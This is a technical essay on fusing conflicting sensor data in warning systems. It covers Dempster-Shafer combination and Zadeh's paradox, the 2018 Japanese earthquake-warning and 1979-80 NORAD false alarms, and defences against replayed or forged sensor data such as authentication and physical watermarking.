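This protection generalises to $2f+1$ sensors of which at most $f$ are faulty. The median always lies within the range of the healthy readings, however extreme or cleverly chosen the faulty ones are. At least $f+1$ readings are at or below the median, and at most $f$ of those are faulty, so at least one healthy reading is at or below it. By the same argument, at least one is at or above it. With only $2f$ sensors, $f$ faulty ones can all report the same false value, and no voting rule can distinguish them from the $f$ healthy ones. Revealing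 a conflict takes only $f+1$ sensors, since at least one healthy reading will differ from the false ones.

The bound assumes that all the sensors measure the same quantity, that the healthy ones are close to the truth, and that the component taking the median works and receives every reading. If several computers vote separately and a faulty participant can send each of them a different value, reaching agreement requires at least $3f+1$ participants, unless messages carry unforgeable signatures. $f$ must also be a true upper limit on the number of faults, and a single common cause can produce more than $f$ faults at once.

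A warning system with two modalities, infrared and radar, can detect that one of them is faulty but can't identify which one by majority vote. The tracking filter's prediction can't serve as an independent third vote, because if a biased radar has been contributing to the track for a minute, the prediction already contains much of the bias.

### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's patient

Averaging makes sense for altitudes but not for categories, since nothing lies halfway between a missile and a satellite. One method for categories is Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Each source divides a total belief of 1 among the options, and can assign some of it to groups of options. An infrared chain might put 0.7 on "missile", 0.2 on "missile or space rocket" and 0.1 on the full list of options to represent ignorance.

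Dempster's rule, in the form that Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, sets out, multiplies the beliefs of two sources and assigns each product to whatever their options have in common:

$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-\kappa}\sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad \kappa = \sum_{B \cap C = \emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the conflict, the sum of all products whose options have nothing in common. The rule discards those products and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

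In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that this rule can assign full belief to a conclusion that every source considers very unlikely. In the version in R Project's *Zadeh Example*, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 chance of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour, while another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. They overlap only on the tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict and rescales, which gives the tumour a belief of 1.

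The same problem can arise outside Dempster-Shafer theory. When all the belief is assigned to single options, Dempster's rule multiplies two probability distributions and rescales the result, which is also a simple way to fuse the outputs of two classifiers.

Defenders reply that Zadeh's example is badly modelled. The first doctor gives concussion a belief of exactly zero, ruling it out, and the second does the same for meningitis. If both doctors are fully reliable, the tumour is the only diagnosis left. The R Project page attributes this argument to Rolf Haenni in 2005 and remodels the case assuming that either doctor might be right. The result assigns 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" and almost nothing to the tumour alone. Denœux reports a similar view, that poor results often come from wrong or incomplete modelling, and notes that the rule assumes reliable sources.

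Zadeh didn't think better modelling was always available. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013), a 1980s paper that went online much later, Zadeh and Ralescu argue that two sources can be combined only if a single population could have produced both without contradiction. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) answers that this objection disappears if each belief is read as conditional on its source.

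The defenders are right about the logic, but their reply requires somebody to decide beforehand how far to doubt each sensor. Shafer's own tool for this is discounting, which multiplies all of a source's beliefs by $1-\alpha$ and moves the remainder to "don't know". Discounting each doctor by 1% ($\alpha = 0.01$) before applying Dempster's rule gives 49% to meningitis, 49% to concussion and 1.5% to the tumour. Since so small an assumption lowers belief in the tumour from certainty to 1.5%, a system shouldn't display the result without its $\kappa$. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* (Lefèvre and Elouedi, 2013) proposes a rule that keeps the conflict visible for this purpose.

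### Learned conflict discounting

A fixed discount suits a sensor with a known failure rate, but not one that fails suddenly. In *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024) compute a new discount for every input. They use evidential networks, which output an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ categories instead of a probability. With $S = K + \sum_k e_k$, the belief in category $k$ is $e_k/S$ and the uncertainty is $u = K/S$, which equals 1 when there is no evidence for any category.

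Two sources conflict, on this definition, only if they differ and are both confident:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \lvert p_k^{(1)} - p_k^{(2)}\rvert \,(1-u_1)(1-u_2).$$

In the simplest version the method multiplies both sources' beliefs by $1-C$, moves the remainder to uncertainty and then averages. It treats both as unreliable because two sources can't settle which one is wrong. Bezirganyan and colleagues recast Zadeh's doctors as two sensors and compare the rules:

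| Rule | First sensor's choice | Second sensor's choice | Option both thought unlikely | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Belief averaging | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Conflict discounting | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.990 |
| Conflict discounting, milder setting | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.003 | 0.690 |

Plain averaging splits the belief sensibly but still reports no uncertainty, which is the flaw of inverse-variance weighting in another form.

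A test of this on real data used five classification datasets and created conflict by replacing one source in each test sample with data from a different category. The score is the chance that a random conflicting sample gets a higher uncertainty than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Conflict discounting scored 1.00 on one dataset, where the next best rule scored 0.72, and 0.80 and 0.71 on two more. It scored only 0.57 and 0.53 on the remaining two. Every source was already uncertain in one of these datasets, and one of the two sources was in the other, so their contradictions barely counted as conflict. The method detects disagreement between confident sources, which is the dangerous kind, but it will detect little when noise has already made a sensor unsure.

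With three or more sources, the method applies the heaviest discount to the source that conflicts with the most others. If one source conflicts with two that agree, and the degree of conflict with each is 0.9, the method reduces its belief values to a hundredth of their original size and those of the other two to a tenth. This is sensible if the outlying source is broken, but it would be harmful if that source were the only sensor in a position to see a real launch.

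*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) applied conflict discounting to a task closer to missile warning, detecting drones with a visible-light and an infrared camera. Fusion raised a combined accuracy score to 0.670, from 0.604 with infrared alone and 0.598 with visible light alone. But discounting made no difference to any measure, because the conflict never exceeded about one part in eight million. The drone was in view in at least 94% of frames, so the cameras' outputs rarely had reason to differ. And when a camera detected nothing, the system treated this as no evidence either way, rather than as evidence that the sky was empty, so it never counted a detection by only one camera as conflict.

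*Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) still prefers Dempster's rule, on the grounds that its rescaling penalises conflicting evidence, and caps the rescaling factor at 1,000 when conflict is nearly total. That reasoning is doubtful, because in Zadeh's example the rescaling turned near-total conflict into full confidence.

Discounting gives a conflicting reading less weight even when the reading is only in the wrong place, as when a misaligned sensor records a real object a few degrees off. *ReSUL* (Wang and Qin, 2026) trains a system that labels street scenes from colour and thermal images to decide, region by region, whether to keep a sensor, exclude it or repair its alignment. During training, when the correct labels are known, a small network learns to predict how much each choice would reduce the error in each region.

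When the thermal image was badly displaced, ReSUL scored 54.6% on a measure of overlap with the correct labels, compared with 47.4% for the best competing method and 37.8% for its baseline network. On clean images, ReSUL matched the baseline. Repair helped more than any other single option on displaced images, but a version of ReSUL without it scored only about 3 points lower and kept most of the gain over the baseline. ReSUL was weak at deciding when to exclude a sensor, and identified only 30% of the regions where dropping the colour camera would have helped. All the faults were synthetic, and the repair network had trained on displacements of the same general kind.

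### When the silent sensor isn't wrong

Sensors can disagree even when none of them is faulty, because they detect different things. In the drone recordings, the two cameras' visibility labels differed in about 5% of frames, and in nearly all of those the drone was visible in infrared but not in visible light. A rule that required both cameras to agree would have discarded those detections.

How much a sensor's silence should count depends on whether it ought to have detected something. If $P_d$ is its chance of detecting a real missile and $P_f$ its chance of a false detection, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by

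$$\frac{1-P_d}{1-P_f}.$$

If a radar has a $P_f$ of 0.01 and the missile is still below its horizon, $P_d$ is no higher than $P_f$, the ratio is 1, and the radar's silence gives no evidence about the infrared alert. Once the missile should be in plain view and $P_d$ is 0.95, the ratio is about 0.05, and continued silence cuts the odds that the alert is real by a factor of about 20. A fusion system should therefore weigh silence differently in the two cases.

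Always treating a sensor's failure to detect anything as a lack of information, as the drone system did, can increase false alarms. The fused system found more drones than either camera alone, but it recognised only 69% of empty frames as empty, against 89% for infrared and 94% for visible light. This is probably because a camera that detects nothing can't cancel out the other's false detection. The false alarms had little effect on the results because the dataset was full of drones, but if only one frame in 1,000 contained a drone, about one alert in 325 would be real.

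### Two earthquakes, one warning

All of these methods assume that the sensors are observing the same event. That assumption failed in Japan's earthquake-warning system on 5 January 2018, when phones sounded an alarm for strong shaking that never came. Free Malaysia Today's *Two minor quakes ‘wrongly trigger’ Japan’s alert system* (2018) reported that millions of people in and around Tokyo received the alarm.

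A magnitude 4.0 earthquake struck western Toyama, and less than three seconds later a magnitude 4.5 earthquake struck off Ibaraki, about 400 km away. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2018) traced the false warning to three processing steps in the software rather than a faulty seismometer. None of the steps involved machine learning.

One of the system's location methods correctly separated the two earthquakes. A check then found that 66.7% of station reports could belong to either one, above the limit of 50%, so the software treated them as a single event and terminated the Ibaraki one. Another location method found the Ibaraki earthquake again. Because the two locations were 400 km apart, within the 500 km limit for "same earthquake", the software moved the existing Toyama event to Ibaraki instead of opening a new one. It then calculated the magnitude from two stations near Toyama without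 checking their distance or timing, so it treated their readings of a small nearby earthquake as readings of a large one 400 km away. The resulting magnitude was 6.4, which corresponds to roughly 700 times the energy of the real Ibaraki earthquake, and the software issued the warning 19 seconds after the first detection.

The limits were generous to keep the system from splitting one great earthquake into several smaller ones. But merging events too readily had already caused false alarms. *How to improve earthquake early warning for multiple simultaneous earthquakes* reports more than 40 in the two months after the great earthquake of 2011, when aftershocks often overlapped. The location method that separated the events correctly in 2018 came out of the effort to fix this problem.

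The data contained evidence against the warning. Both Toyama readings peaked before any wave from Ibaraki could have reached those stations, and the stations near Ibaraki had not recorded the shaking that a magnitude 6.4 earthquake would cause. The agency's first remedy was a test that compares the estimated magnitude with the shaking measured near the supposed source. When the agency reran the event, the test rejected the inflated magnitudes and the system issued no excessive warning.

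The same question arises when missile-warning software joins an infrared track to a radar track. If the matching limits are too loose, the software could join the heat of a fire to the echo of a satellite, and each sensor would appear to confirm the other.

### Choosing a response

Once a test finds a conflict, the system has to output something. The table applies the main options to the altitude example, where the radar reads 105 km and the satellites read 100 km.

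| Response | Output | Error if the radar is wrong | Error if the satellites are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 104 ± 0.9 km | 4 km | 1 km |
| Discount both | 104 ± 2 km | 4 km | 1 km |
| Choose the radar | 105 ± 1 km | 5 km | none |
| Choose the satellites | 100 ± 2 km | none | 5 km |
| Abstain | no estimate | – | – |
| Show the conflict | both readings, marked as inconsistent | depends on the person | depends on the person |

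Discounting here multiplies both variances by 5, just enough to bring $T$ down to 1. The estimate stays the same, but the reported uncertainty becomes large enough that a 4 km error would be unsurprising. For a tracker that has to keep running, this is usually better than plain averaging. Choosing one sensor is best when there is independent evidence about which one failed, but without that evidence the system may keep the faulty sensor.

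When one kind of error does more harm than the other, a system can be designed to favor the less harmful one. Before adding a method that predicts shaking directly from nearby shaking, the Japan Meteorological Agency decided to issue whichever was larger, the new method's prediction or the existing one's. A year later, the agency reported in *緊急地震速報評価・改善検討会技術部会（第９回）の報告* (2019), an account of its technical committee's work, that fewer predictions were too low but more predictions near the source were too high. That trade-off is reasonable when a false alarm frightens people and takes a few minutes of their time, but it would be a bad one for a warning that might prompt a nuclear launch.

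A system can also wait for more sensors to report. Seismometers on the sea floor can tilt and exaggerate strong shaking, so the agency proposed waiting until several stations had reported and then ignoring the highest few values. When it tried this with three stations and removed the top two values, early overestimates largely disappeared, but no magnitude was available in the first 10 seconds after an earthquake began.

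Abstaining means waiting without a time limit, and a warning system that issues no alert during a real attack has missed it. Abstaining also requires a threshold low enough for the system's uncertainty to exceed it sometimes. Suttorp and colleagues built a gate to withhold detections when fused uncertainty was too high. With conflict discounting, however, uncertainty on eligible frames peaked at 0.046, below the lowest threshold they tried, so the gate never withheld a detection.

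Showing the conflict to a person also takes time, but it is the only response in the table that can bring in facts the software lacks, such as a radar under repair or a space launch announced that morning. It is the strongest option for an alert that could lead to retaliation. The display would need to show each sensor's own reading, the result of the consistency test, and whether each sensor should have been able to detect the object. Showing each sensor's own reading requires separate detection chains.

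## Why are replayed or forged data harder to detect than faults?

A broken sensor usually leaves signs: a frozen value, excess noise, or a jump that no real object could make. Replayed data lack these signs because they came from a working system. Forged data can lack them too, if the forger knows what real data look like. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on factory machine tools, draws a similar contrast between crude falsification, such as reversing the sign of a signal, which often creates an immediate inconsistency, and replay, which gives the detector false but statistically normal data.

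### A test that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that ran missile warning from Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. A test scenario had entered the live display, and the Soviet Union had launched nothing. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom forwarded through the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

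Brown wrote that the operators could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and that they correctly began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon's command center called a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president. The Threat Assessment Conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then NORAD had sent up fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

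The sensors had worked throughout. The infrared satellites detected no launches, and the radars detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 of them approaching. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies within a minute because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers.

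A consistency test on the displayed missiles alone would probably have found little wrong, since a test scenario is designed to resemble an attack. The output of the faulty chip behind the June 1980 alarms was easier to recognise as false because it followed no logical pattern, as Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

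Accounts differ on how the data got into the live system. Newspapers at the time reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, and Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) also says a technician inserted a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls the tape story a distortion. It says attack-simulation software was testing NORAD's new computers, and its output passed into the regular display for no known reason. The U.S. Space Force likewise describes a planned software test meant to use an off-line backup system.

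After four months of investigation, Hartinger (1980), the general in command of NORAD, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that tests could not reproduce the exact failure and that the cause might be human error, computer error or both.

The accounts also disagree about how far the alarm spread. Brown told Carter that the military did not activate any nuclear-armed aircraft or raise the alert level of any nuclear forces. Wright reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, while Kimball (2019) reports that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event, but he also had reason to reassure the president. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. Brown gives six minutes, perhaps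 only because he measured to a different endpoint.

The date of the best-known episode is uncertain. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call at night reporting 250 missiles and then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the episode to 9 November 1979, which fits the quoted memoir's claim that exercise tapes were to blame. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

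### Two more in March 1980

Four months later, NORAD received test data as real data on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains two memos about these incidents, one a draft by the Joint Chiefs' staff and the other a report by William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering.

On 5 March, technicians were checking PAVE PAWS West, a new radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles that was not yet in service. Two simulation runs went well, but in the third the radar's computer treated one simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD, which convened a conference about a minute after the tape started. Perry wrote that NORAD recognised the error immediately. The error occurred in the radar software that matches detections to objects, so the track left the radar site without being marked as simulated.

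On 6 March, the military was testing the chain from a warning satellite to the command posts. Everyone involved had had 72 hours' notice, and lights at NORAD indicated a test. But a switch at a ground station in Australia was in the wrong position, so test data went out as real. According to the Joint Chiefs' draft, the operator in Australia set the switch wrongly, while according to Perry's version, an operator at Buckley, a base in Colorado, gave Australia the wrong order. A cover note recommends tabling the Joint Chiefs' draft because "it is poorly written", but that is a weak reason to prefer Perry's version.

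Military forces took no action in response to either event. Both happened while a general was monitoring the test at NORAD, so the people receiving the false data already knew that a test was under way, unlike the operators in November.

### Why a residual test misses a replay

In these cases test data falsely indicated an attack, but a replay can also hide a real one. If a recording from a period without launches replaces the live data, the screen shows nothing during a launch, and the usual test on residuals may not reveal the substitution.

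The filter introduced earlier shows why. Suppose it tracks one quantity that is multiplied by $a$ at each step, apart from random noise. If $\hat{x}_k$ is the filter's prediction for step $k$ and $y_k$ the sensor's reading, the next prediction is

$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = a\,[\hat{x}_k + K(y_k - \hat{x}_k)] = a(1-K)\,\hat{x}_k + aK\,y_k.$$

Now let readings from $T$ steps earlier replace the live ones. The filter is processing the same data for a second time, and only its starting point is different. Call the mismatch $d_k = \hat{x}_k - \hat{x}_{k-T}$. Subtracting the earlier run from the present one gives

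$$d_{k+1} = a(1-K)\,d_k, \qquad r^{\text{replay}}_k = r_{k-T} - d_k,$$

where $r$ is the residual. If $a(1-K)$ lies between −1 and 1, the mismatch dies away, and the residual becomes a copy of the one from $T$ steps earlier. That residual came from a healthy sensor, so it exceeds the alarm threshold only as often as healthy residuals do. With $a = 1$ and $K = 4/5$, a mismatch of 5 km at the start of the replay shrinks to 1 km after one step and 0.2 km after two.

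For linear systems with many variables and automatic control, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli worked out the equivalent condition in 2009. Let the matrix $A$ describe how the system evolves, $B$ how control inputs affect it and $C$ what the sensors measure, and let $L$ be the controller's gain. The mismatch is then multiplied at each step by

$$(A + BL)(I - KC).$$

If every eigenvalue of this matrix has an absolute value below 1, the mismatch dies away and the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate. This result also assumes that the system is in a steady state during both the recording and the replay, and that the controller adds no secret signal. If an eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value, the mismatch generally grows until the detector responds. This can happen even when the filter and controller are each stable on their own.

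Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection*, extend the result to nonlinear systems, in which effects need not be proportional to causes. Their detector averages the squared residual over a window of length $\sigma$:

$$g(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\int_{t-\sigma}^{t} \lVert y(s) - \hat{y}(s)\rVert^2\,ds,$$

and raises an alarm when $g$ exceeds a threshold. They replace the eigenvalue condition with a more general one: two copies of the estimator that start from different states, but receive the same data, must converge. If this holds, and the window is no longer than the recording, then $g$ during a replay is at most the average over the recorded healthy residuals plus a term that shrinks with time.

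So the failure doesn't depend on linearity. The detector may still respond just after the replay begins, when the estimate is furthest from the recording, but a defender can't count on this, because in a system with a regular cycle the recording may closely match the current state.

The proposition gives conditions under which the test can fail, but doesn't show that it fails for every nonlinear system. Engineers could in principle build an estimator that diverges when it receives old data. But Chen and colleagues point out that a replay alone might then destabilise the whole system, and that such an estimator is usually hard to design.

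A warning satellite's scene also never quite reaches a steady state, because clouds and sunlight change, so a recording from yesterday would show different clouds from today's. A filter that receives only the tracks would miss the difference because signal processing has already removed the background, but comparing the raw images with current weather data might reveal it.

### Forged readings that agree

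Forged data can pass a residual test even if it isn't replayed, as long as all the false readings are consistent with each other. Suppose three equally accurate sensors measure an altitude of 100 km, with no noise. The best estimate is the average of the three readings, and each residual is a reading minus that average.

| Change to the data | Readings (km) | Estimate (km) | Residuals (km) | Sum of squares |
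|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 km added to one | 103, 100, 100 | 101 | 2, −1, −1 | 6 |
| 3 km added to two | 103, 103, 100 | 102 | 1, 1, −2 | 6 |
| 3 km added to all | 103, 103, 103 | 103 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Falsifying all three readings causes the largest error in the estimate but leaves no residual. When only two are false, the residuals show a conflict, but the largest residual belongs to the one correct sensor.

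The general form uses a vector $z$ of all the readings and a matrix $H$ that converts the unknown quantities $x$ into the readings they should produce, so that $z = Hx + \text{noise}$. A weighted least-squares estimate is $\hat{x} = (H^\top W H)^{-1}H^\top W z$, where $W$ holds the weights, and the residual is $r = z - H\hat{x}$. If someone adds $Hc$ to the readings, for any vector $c$, the estimate moves by exactly $c$ and the new residual is

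$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} = r.$$

In the table, $H$ is a column of three ones and $c$ is 3. The same algebra applies to a whole track. If the unknowns are a missile's initial altitude and rate of climb, the readings at 0, 1 and 2 seconds could be 3, 3.5 and 4 km too high. They would perfectly fit a missile that started 3 km higher and climbed half a kilometre a second faster. No threshold on the residual can detect this, because the false readings match a flight that could have happened.

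Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter described the problem in 2009 for electricity grids, whose operators use this kind of estimate to monitor power flows. Defenders can also use the algebra to decide which sensors to protect. A change of the form $Hc$ alters every reading that depends on the quantities in $c$. If a defender protects one of the three altitude sensors from tampering, the forger can't change all three, and any change to the other two leaves a residual. For altitude and rate of climb together, two protected readings at different times are enough. The defender also has to record which readings are protected, or a majority vote could discard the protected one.

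### Proof of origin and proof of freshness

The standard protection against forged messages is cryptographic authentication. The sensor and the receiver share a secret key $k$. For each message $m$, the sensor computes a short tag and sends it along:

$$\text{tag} = F_k(m, n).$$

The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Without the key, nobody can feasibly change the message and produce the right tag. (A digital signature does a similar job with a private key for signing and a public one for checking.) The tag is computed from $n$ as well as $m$ because a tag computed from $m$ alone would still be valid when an old message was replayed.

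The value $n$ can be a timestamp, a counter or a random number. A timestamp lets the receiver reject any message older than, say, two seconds, but only if the clocks at both ends are right and nobody can tamper with them. A counter that increases with every message needs no clock, but the receiver has to remember the last value, even after a restart. The receiver can also send a random one-time number and require the sensor to include it in the reply. This proves that the reply is new, but it needs a two-way link. For a satellite about 36,000 km up, the round trip takes roughly a quarter of a second, which is short enough for missile warning.

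Chen and colleagues describe a related method in which the sensor's end and the receiver hold matching random numbers. The sensor's end encodes each measurement with one of these numbers, and the receiver decodes it with the matching one. If data are replayed, the receiver decodes them with the wrong number and gets incorrect values. The method can be used only where the two ends can stay synchronised, which requires information shared in advance or an additional channel.

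All these methods prove where a message came from or when it was sent, but not that it is true. A heater next to a thermometer produces false readings with valid tags. It also matters where the system adds the tag. In 1979, if NORAD's computers had signed their warnings to the other command posts, the signatures would have been valid, because those computers did send the warnings. Signatures added on board each satellite and at each radar would have been more useful, because the test scenario behind the warnings would have had none.

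Authentication also doesn't help much against people with legitimate access, because someone who maintains a system may hold the keys and passwords needed to make a false reading look genuine. In July 2022, Spain's National Police announced the arrest of two former employees of a company that had maintained the country's radiation-alert network. According to the police, the two broke into the network between March and June 2021 and disconnected more than 300 of its roughly 800 gamma-ray sensors. This attack removed data instead of forging them, so the operators could see that readings were missing.

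In February 2022, several radiation monitors at Chernobyl showed sudden rises as Russian troops took over the area. Ukraine's nuclear regulator attributed the rises to military vehicles stirring up contaminated soil. Other scientists later argued that disturbed soil could not account for them, and the security researcher Ruben Santamarta argued in 2023 that somebody had fabricated the data. Valid digital signatures could have shown whether the published numbers came from the monitors, but somebody would have had to take another instrument to a monitor to find out what had happened there.

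### Keeping exercises apart from live data

The obvious defence against accidental replay is a label that marks exercise data. It works only if every program and person handling the data preserves the label and acts on it. In March 1980 this safeguard failed twice, once in a radar's software and once at a single switch.

A safer design makes exercise data unusable on the live system. For example, engineers could give exercises their own cryptographic key so that live displays would reject exercise messages. After the June 1980 alarms, NORAD applied a simpler version of this idea by changing its routine line-check messages so that they no longer had the format of an attack warning.

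Testing software on separate computers gives stronger protection. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD officials asked for an isolated test computer before the false alarm of November 1979 but were refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test facility for $16 million. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, concluded that this type of false alert should not recur because software was no longer tested on the live system.

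That conclusion holds for software tests, but not every exercise can be moved to a separate building. The test of 6 March 1980 was meant to check that a real satellite station and real command posts worked together. Any test of the complete chain has to send artificial data over at least some live links, so it still depends on labels and switches.

### Checking against the physical world

The direct feeds that exposed the false attack of November 1979 were a physical cross-check, which needs a path that the false data haven't reached. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent their data straight to all four major command posts, while every other warning sensor reported only to NORAD, which passed on its own analysis. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's display with the satellites' data. But SAC received the results of the radars that tracked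 intercontinental missiles only through NORAD. An error in NORAD's computers could have affected those results, and SAC would have had no original data to compare them with.

Comparing sensors is better at detecting a faked attack than a hidden one. If two working sensors detect nothing, that is strong evidence against a report of 2,200 missiles. But if somebody replays old infrared data showing no launch while the radar detects a real missile, officers see only that the sensors disagree, and they might attribute the radar track to a fault.

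### Watermarks

Physical watermarking tests whether data are live by making a small, secret change to the physical system and looking for its effect in the measurements. A controller adds a random signal $\phi$ to its commands, for example to vary a motor's speed slightly. Because the controller generated $\phi$, it can calculate the expected response and subtract it from live measurements. A recording contains the response to an older $\phi$, so the subtraction leaves a mismatch.

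Suppose the watermark has variance $s^2$, its effect on the measurement is $b\phi$, and the ordinary residual has variance $\sigma^2$. During a replay, the old effect is present and the detector subtracts the new one, so the residual's variance rises to

$$\sigma^2 + 2b^2s^2.$$

If the typical effect of the watermark is half the size of the ordinary noise, this equals $1.5\,\sigma^2$. Averaged over 200 independent readings, the squared residual would be about $(1 \pm 0.1)\,\sigma^2$ for live data and $(1.5 \pm 0.15)\,\sigma^2$ for a replay. A threshold can separate the two fairly well. A stronger watermark would separate them with fewer readings but disturb the machine more.

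Chen and colleagues work out this trade-off for nonlinear systems. They choose the watermark's strength to maximise its guaranteed effect on the residual during a replay, while keeping the disturbance to the plant below a set limit. If the lowest possible value of $g$ during a replay is higher than the highest possible value in normal operation, a threshold between the two gives no false alarms and no misses. This guarantee assumes that noise never exceeds a known bound and that the attacker doesn't know the watermark. The input must also affect the measurement immediately, or the designers must define an additional output that it does affect immediately. The watermark must not repeat, because a recording could then contain the current one. Chen and colleagues suggest using a series of random coin flips or the output of a chaotic system for the watermark.

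Aftabi and colleagues' system keeps the watermark weak while everything looks normal and strengthens it when the detector detects signs of a possible attack. It detected replays faster and harmed control performance less than the alternatives they compared in tests on an emulated machine-tool controller, a simulated mechanical system and a real stepper motor.

The clearest measurement of what a watermark contributes comes from Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*. They simulate a robot arm that uses a camera to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. A neural network predicts how a compressed version of the camera image should change after each command, and the detector compares this with the image that arrives. Each condition had 30 runs:

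| Result | No watermark | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Replays detected | 0 | 29 |
| False alarms in runs without a replay | 0 | 6 |

In the remaining replay run, the detector had raised an alarm before the replay began. The median delay was 1.23 seconds. Without the watermark, the learned predictor missed every replay, as the theory would suggest. But false alarms in one clean run out of five would be far too many for missile warning, though they are more tolerable for a robot arm, which can stop.

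All three studies put the watermark into commands that move a machine. None applies it to a warning sensor, so how well it would work there can only be inferred. Radar looks promising because it sends out its own signal. If a radar chose each pulse at random from 1,000 waveforms, a recorded echo would match the current pulse only once in 1,000 times and would almost never match several in a row. The check would miss a device that receives the live pulse and returns a copy, because the copy would have the right waveform. It would also require access to the raw echoes. In 1979 the false data appeared as missiles on a display, after the stage at which any radar could have checked a waveform.

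An infrared satellite observes passively and can't affect a missile's exhaust, so it can't put a watermark into the event it observes. Its operators could still shift its line of sight by small secret amounts and check that stars or coastlines move across the image to match. This would expose an old recording, but a forger who measured the shift from the live image could add a bright spot that moves with the coastline.

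Aftabi and colleagues also mention watermarks that alter a sensor's output instead of a control input. A satellite could use one, but the mark would enter the data after the detector had measured the scene. It would therefore prove only that the data recently passed through that satellite's electronics, which is about what a timestamped signature proves.

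## How much does agreement between sensors prove?

A fault, replay or forgery in one channel can look normal, so the usual protection is to confirm the reading with another sensor. In missile warning, this rule is called dual phenomenology, and it requires confirmation by two systems that use different physical principles. How well this works depends on how rare missile attacks are and how often both systems are wrong at the same time.

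### What the rule requires

SBIRS satellites detect thousands of non-missile events a year, including explosions, fires and plane crashes, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. A radar can help rule these out because no missile comes over the horizon afterwards, while a second infrared satellite would only detect the same event again.

Published accounts differ on when the US rule applies. Saltini and colleagues describe it as a condition for any alert. Richter and Tom's analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026), describes it as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. On Richter and Tom's account, a single sensor could trigger conferences and precautions before the rule applied. In March 1980, for example, NORAD convened a conference over a simulated target from one radar.

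*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, in the redacted version that the military released in 2018. (Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute is not the Hays who wrote *On the Precipice*.) The command may have replaced the instruction since. The instruction rates warning coverage by the ability to detect intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles with both infrared and radar. Each system counts as "green" if it covers at least 75% of the threat area. If their gaps fell in different places, two green systems could overlap in only half of the area, and a launch elsewhere could not be detected by both.

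For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, the instruction prioritizes speed. Warnings rely mainly on infrared satellites, and commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning.

With some weapons, officers who insist on confirmation from two types of sensor may get it too late or not at all. The Mitchell Institute (2022) warned that US ground radars cannot track new low-flying hypersonic missiles early enough to give warning. Cruise missiles and bombers are harder for infrared sensors to detect because their signatures are weak, as Richter and Tom point out.

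### Two confirmations of a rare event

Bayes' rule gives the value of a confirmation:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{confirmed})}{P(\text{no attack}\mid\text{confirmed})} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})} \times \frac{P(\text{confirmed}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{confirmed}\mid\text{no attack})}.$$

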